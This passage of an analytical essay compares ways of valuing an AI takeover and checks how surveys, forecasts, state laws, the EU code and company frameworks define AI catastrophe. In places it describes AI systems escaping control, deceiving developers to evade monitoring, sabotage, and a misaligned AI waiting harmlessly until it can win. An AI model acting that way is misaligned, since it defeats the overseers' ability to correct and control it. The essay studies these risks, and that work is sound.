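ΔEV = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)(*K*_b − *C*_b) + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b) + (1 − *P*ₓ)(*C*ₓ − *C*_b).

Preventing a takeover is now worth less, because the AIs would produce something of value anyway. The new last term is the gain from making the AIs better in case they take over.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of takeover, and that the future is worth 0.5 under human control and 0.15 after a takeover. Cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.15) = 0.0035. Raising the value of a takeover from 0.15 to 0.20 gains 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.01, nearly three times as much. These invented numbers illustrate why someone who uses the allocation criterion might care about the values of AIs they hope will never hold power.

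### Can anyone predict effects over billions of years?

All these calculations assume that people can tell which actions make the distant future better. Barnett doubts this and points out that almost nobody judges anything else by its effects on the distant future. A government would persuade no one if it proposed a devastating war because the benefits would arrive over the next billion years. Barnett therefore judges AI mainly by its effects on people alive today.

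One way to include this doubt is to discount the future by a fixed percentage every year. But at 1% a year, an effect a million years away is multiplied by a fraction with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. A participant in the online debate objected that this amounts to giving no weight to the torture of vast numbers of people in a million years. The participant would instead apply a single discount for uncertainty, perhaps counting future effects at a tenth or a hundredth of their full value. Even at a hundredth, the adding-up method makes case B 250 billion times as bad as case A.

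This reply works less well if people don't know which outcome is better than if they know but are unsure how much they can influence it. In case B, the AIs' waste is part of the description, but nobody watching a real takeover could be sure what the AIs would do with the stars. If the AIs were equally likely to do better or worse than people by the same amount, the expected loss would be zero, however many stars there were.

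In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that people can't apply this doubt selectively. He says that calling AI takeover bad in the long run already requires judging that AIs would build a worse civilisation than people would. Someone willing to judge that has no obvious reason to refuse to judge whether the future would go better with the United States or China dominant. People who refuse to make either judgement can still oppose a takeover, but only because of what it would do to those alive at the time.

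### Washing out and lock-in

Another objection is that the effects of today's events fade. Empires fall and religions change, so the aims of the first AIs to hold power might matter no more in a million years than the aims of a Bronze Age king do now. On this view, only extinction has lasting effects, because it would leave the universe permanently empty.

MacAskill doubts that even human extinction would leave the resources of space unused. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space. That leaves only about a 25% chance that this region would stay empty. Preventing human extinction would therefore mostly affect who uses the resources rather than whether anyone does.

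AI takeover fits the objection even less well, because the AIs would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. If an empty universe is the only outcome with lasting effects, the allocation criterion gives almost no reason to prevent a takeover. MacAskill and Assadi make a similar point about Maxipok. Someone who believes other effects don't last should try to keep civilisation going, whoever runs it, and wouldn't prioritise AI alignment.

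The main reply is that AI could stop effects from fading over time. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI with general, human-level abilities would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to build institutions that pursue them, for at least millions and plausibly trillions of years. The paper calls this *lock-in*, meaning that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely afterwards.

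MacAskill describes how a dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution. It could store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident would destroy them all. It could also keep the original version and reload it from time to time to check that later versions still have the same aims. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution meant.

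Many of the usual causes of change would also disappear. Rulers could live indefinitely as software, or design subjects who wanted to obey. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. A regime doesn't need all this from the start, because if it can secure power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

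A commenter on the *Beyond Existential Risk* paper found it hard to imagine an AI that never learned anything new. New evidence could change what it thought its aims required, or even what the words in them meant. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, which might let a civilisation escape given enough time. Checking copies against the original would catch changes in the AI, but would not reveal that its constitution meant something unexpected in another galaxy.

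Lock-in also answers only half of the doubt about the far future, because it explains why an effect would last but not what the effect would be. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. He accepts that an effect has to be predictable as well as lasting. It is fairly easy to believe that a takeover's effects would last, since AIs with all the power would have no rivals to overthrow them, but much harder to predict what they would do with that power.

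### What the weights change in practice

People who worry about AI takeover can try to prevent it, make it less deadly, or give AIs better values in case AIs do take over. The next table uses the same invented numbers and assumes that a takeover kills half of humanity on average.

| Change | Expected lives saved among people now alive | Gain in the value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover falls from 20% to 19% | 40 million | 0.0035 |
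| Average share killed in a takeover falls from 50% to 45% | 80 million | Almost 0 |
| Value of the future after a takeover rises from 0.15 to 0.20 | None, unless the AIs also become less willing to kill | 0.01 |

Only preventing a takeover clearly helps by both criteria, though it would not help with allocation if AIs were likely to use resources better than people would. Work on the AIs' values might also save lives, because even a weak concern for people could keep them alive after a takeover. The table leaves out how difficult each change would be, which could easily matter more than any of the table's figures.

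The criteria conflict most clearly over reducing the death toll. Greenblatt mentions in notes for Redwood Research that some measures could save lives in failed takeover attempts without stopping AIs from eventually taking over. Better pandemic defences might be an example. Such measures could be among the most valuable work available by the harm criterion. But MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people who care about the long run should focus on decisions that change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Saving 80 million people would fall far short of that unless it also changed who controlled the future.

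The two criteria also support different lengths of delay for AI. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Counting only living people leads to the same conclusions. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut would save an expected 800 million lives, far more than the 62 million people who die in a year. A one-point cut would save an expected 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million who die in ten years. Barnett favours faster development because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it.

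Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people should change few decisions. The AIs would waste the same resources either way, and even 25% is two billion people.

That argument is convincing about whether to prevent a takeover, but less so about how much to give up to prevent one. The table below shows the longest delay worth accepting to cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point. It assumes that well-behaved AI would prevent all 62 million ordinary deaths a year, that a takeover would waste all the resources, and that the stars stay usable for a billion years.

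| How someone weighs the criteria | If a takeover kills 25% | If a takeover kills 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only deaths of living people | 4 months | 14 months |
| Both criteria scored from 0 to 1, with equal weight | 19 months | 29 months |
| Adding up all lives, including future ones | About 10 million years | About 10 million years |

In practice, nobody would wait millions of years, because nuclear war and other dangers would continue in the meantime. A participant in the online debate guessed that people who give most weight to the far future should delay until another year would reduce the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares only about living people and sees strongly diminishing returns to wealth and long life, the participant guessed that the delay should end when another year would reduce the risk by about one percentage point.

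## What surveys, laws and company rules count as a catastrophe

The weight given to a loss only matters if somebody has recorded that loss. The people who write survey questions, laws and company policies choose which losses to record, and most of them choose deaths, injuries and financial losses.

Applying a definition to the four hypothetical cases can show what it measures. Cases A and D differ only in the deaths, so a definition that treats them alike isn't measuring harm. It isn't measuring allocation if it treats B and D alike, since those cases differ only in what the AIs do with the resources.

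### Carlsmith's last two premises

Carlsmith argues from six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The fourth is that AI systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. The fifth, at 40%, is that some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth, at 95%, is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

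The 40% reflects the large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all control. People might respond to early failures with recalls, bans and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to build less nuclear power. Such a response is more likely if AI improves gradually. But a world that had already let AIs do so much damage would be in serious trouble, and if safe systems cost more or performed worse, careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

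Carlsmith admits to having given little thought to the 95%. It rests mainly on doubt that AIs would come to want good things as they became more intelligent. An AI programmed to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter, let alone to reduce poverty. AIs might still be kind because cooperation benefits them, but clever, strategic humans have committed plenty of atrocities, and Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on that incentive when the AIs are far stronger than people.

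The 95% applies only to disempowerment that people didn't choose. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AIs may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, provided people choose it knowingly.

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by 2070. Including the sixth, the chance that losing control also means losing the future's value, lowers the total only slightly, to 5.1%. Suppose someone agreed with Carlsmith's first five probabilities but thought the AIs had an even chance of using resources about as well as people. They would put the sixth at 50%, and their total would be 2.7%. Carlsmith later gave an estimate of more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises.

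Neither the fifth nor the sixth premise requires anyone to die. All four cases satisfy the fifth, so it measures loss of control rather than harm or allocation. The sixth distinguishes case B from case D.

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises. The last premise, which combines the original fourth, fifth and sixth, is that misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it a probability of 20%. A reader who thinks that is too high might doubt that AIs would disempower humans or that this would be an existential catastrophe, and a single number isn't enough to tell which. The best-known survey of AI researchers has the same problem.

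### Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

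| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The third row's median is twice the first's, though it should be no higher, because failing to control AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to disaster. The real difference is small. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median shifts from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents answering 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%. The means vary more, at 16.2% for the question in the first row and 9% for "extremely bad" effects.

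The word "similarly" causes a bigger difficulty, because respondents have to decide whether case B, in which everyone lives comfortably on Earth and the AIs waste the rest, is as severe as extinction. It nearly is by the allocation criterion, but it is far less severe by the harm criterion. The survey doesn't record what respondents decided. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, someone who counts every takeover and sees no other danger could answer 5% while putting extinction at only 1.25%. Someone who doesn't count case B could also answer 5% and mean extinction alone.

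Survey questions about extinction alone don't have this ambiguity. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 3% among AI experts. Both figures are lower than most of the AI Impacts answers, but they came from different people, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

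*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event, with a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The organisers had added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and more than two years of rapid AI progress had passed since the researchers answered. We therefore can't tell how much the changes to the question contributed to the difference.

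Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the AI Impacts framing and reports a complaint that speculation about the far future distracts people from discrimination, lost privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good answer to one version of this criticism, that people worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very capable AI also gave a median of 5%. This makes it more likely that the 5% is typical of AI researchers, but it doesn't clarify which outcomes they were giving a 5% chance.

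Respondents to the survey also rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. The scenario in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh for extreme concern. The one in which AIs with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce people's role in decisions ranked tenth. Researchers may consider lost influence less bad than a catastrophe, or just less likely. Grace and colleagues point out that the ratings don't separate badness from likelihood.

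### Thresholds in deaths

Forecasters prefer questions whose answers can eventually be checked, and deaths are easier to count than severity is to measure. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about two thresholds and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

The lower threshold was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability of this at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. The higher threshold was a catastrophe related to AI in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100.

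Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 16 million times the lower threshold, so the large difference in answers isn't surprising. "The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050" could be 62% or 1%, depending on the threshold. The higher figure is also weak evidence about the chance of a takeover, because forecasters mostly expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from faults that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

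The two parts of the lower threshold, 50 deaths and $100 billion in damage, are oddly matched. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so $100 billion is worth 10,000 lives. An event is therefore much more likely to qualify by killing people than by destroying property.

Case A passes both thresholds if the killing is quick. AIs that killed half of humanity evenly over a century would kill about 2.5% in each five-year period and never reach 10%. Case B can't pass either threshold on deaths.

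The institute also used a broader definition in an earlier project on why people disagree about AI risk, where an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". According to a forum comment by Jhrosenberg, who worked on the project, collapse meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. World output is now over $100 trillion. This definition would include a ruined planet, but not one where people lived comfortably after losing everything else. One objection in the discussion was that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe expected from AI, since the economy and the population needn't shrink that far in a typical takeover.

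Greenblatt suggested asking about cases where nobody intended the AIs in control to be successors, or where the people who appointed them would later wish the AIs had been better aligned. This comes much closer to case B. But a judge would have to work out what a group of people would think in hindsight, and Greenblatt called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex.

### California and New York

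Two American states have written a definition of AI catastrophe into law. *California SB 53* (2025) concerns "frontier" models, roughly those trained with the most computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things.

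One of these is giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others are committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the model's developer or user. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists exclusions, including harm from information that is already public and lawful activity by the federal government.

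The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An early draft of the California bill had also used a threshold of 100 people. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" in March 2026, so both states now use the same thresholds. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

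Nobody dies in case B, but it could still count under both laws as a theft. The AIs take power by force or fraud, and they might steal data centres or money to do it. A single theft of that kind could easily exceed $1 billion, and a model that evades control is on the list. Case D would qualify only in the same way, because a galaxy that nobody owns isn't property. If the AIs left everyone's belongings alone, neither case would count.

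Slow losses are even harder to fit into these definitions. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing influence through billions of small decisions over many years, with no single incident that a lawyer could cite.

New York's rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the relevant definition, which includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". One injury is enough, a much lower threshold than 50, but a model that escaped and hurt nobody wouldn't meet it. Another part of the definition, which doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, might still cover the escape. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Catastrophic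 risk here still means a risk of deaths, injuries and lost property.

### The European code and company frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four *systemic risks* that companies signing its safety chapter agree to assess. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone dies. All four takeover cases would qualify, so the code does not distinguish a takeover that leads to a good use of resources from one that leads to a bad use.

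Company frameworks differ, and companies rewrite them often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used nearly the same figures in its examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets thresholds by what a model can do, and its 2025 version also covers misaligned models that might stop people from directing them or shutting them down.

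*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser phrase, assessing the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to "later catastrophic outcomes". The word "later" usefully covers an AI that harms nobody today but weakens the safeguards on its successors. Whether the phrase covers case B depends on what "catastrophic" includes.

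| Definition | What qualifies | What it measures | Does case B qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's fifth premise | Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | Loss of control | Yes, and so does D |
| Carlsmith's sixth premise | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Allocation | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Whatever the respondent has in mind | Depends on the respondent |
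| Forecasting Research Institute, lower threshold | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Harm | Only through damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, higher threshold | Over 10% of people die within five years | Harm | No |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property, in one incident | Harm | Only through property |
| EU code (2025) | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Loss of control | Yes, and so does D |
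| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Harm | Only through economic damage |

Most of the definitions that measure harm do so crudely. Under SB 53, an accident that kills 51 people and a takeover that kills four billion are both catastrophes, with no distinction in severity. That may not matter for a rule that only determines what a company has to assess, but it makes these thresholds a poor guide to how much to give up to avoid a takeover.

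### Catastrophic harm in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic applies the idea of catastrophic harm in its risk reports. In one, Bowman and colleagues concluded that in the summer of 2025 the risk from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, independently reviewed that report. It also reviewed an unredacted version of a later report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

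Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 focuses on the dangers of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover harms such as misleading information and mass job losses.

The risk of catastrophic harm from a model can be low even when its aims are very uncertain, because the aims of a model too weak to take over have little effect on the risk today. If an AI did take over, its aims would largely determine what happened to the resources. As models become more capable, a finding of low risk becomes less reassuring unless the evidence about safeguards and aims improves too.

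### Should rules count only harm that people can measure?

There is a good case for thresholds like California's. After an incident, investigators can count the dead and estimate the damage, and a company and a regulator who disagree about much else can still agree on whether 50 people died. These thresholds also don't require anyone to decide whether possible future people matter, since every common moral view counts the deaths of living people as bad. A legislature would struggle to pass a law that depended on how much value AIs would create in other galaxies, and courts could not apply it.

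The critics in Scientific American would want to focus on even more immediate harms, those already happening. But their argument doesn't support death thresholds, because discrimination and lost privacy don't meet those either.

Measuring harm may reveal a takeover too late to stop it. A misaligned AI that was waiting for a safe moment to act would look harmless until it had enough power to win, and in case B it would still look fairly harmless afterwards. A regulator who waited for 50 deaths before acting would see nothing wrong while the AI could still be stopped.

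A defender of the laws can reply that a law can protect galaxies without mentioning them. All four cases involve AIs escaping human control, so a rule that prevents escape also prevents case B, whether or not it was written with the far future in mind. I think this is a convincing reason to leave allocation out of the law. It is also a reason to treat an escape as serious even if nobody gets hurt. The European code does this, but part of New York's reporting rule does not.

 

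Loss of control is harder to measure than deaths, but evaluators can look for it without counting deaths or adopting a theory of value. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents run inside a company without its authorisation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment.

Survey designers have less reason to leave out allocation, because respondents can give opinions that no court could enforce. They could follow Carlsmith and ask for the probability that people permanently lose control and the probability that this ruins the future. They could also ask how many people would die. Someone who expected case A and someone who expected case B would then give different answers, whereas both might answer 5% to the AI Impacts question.
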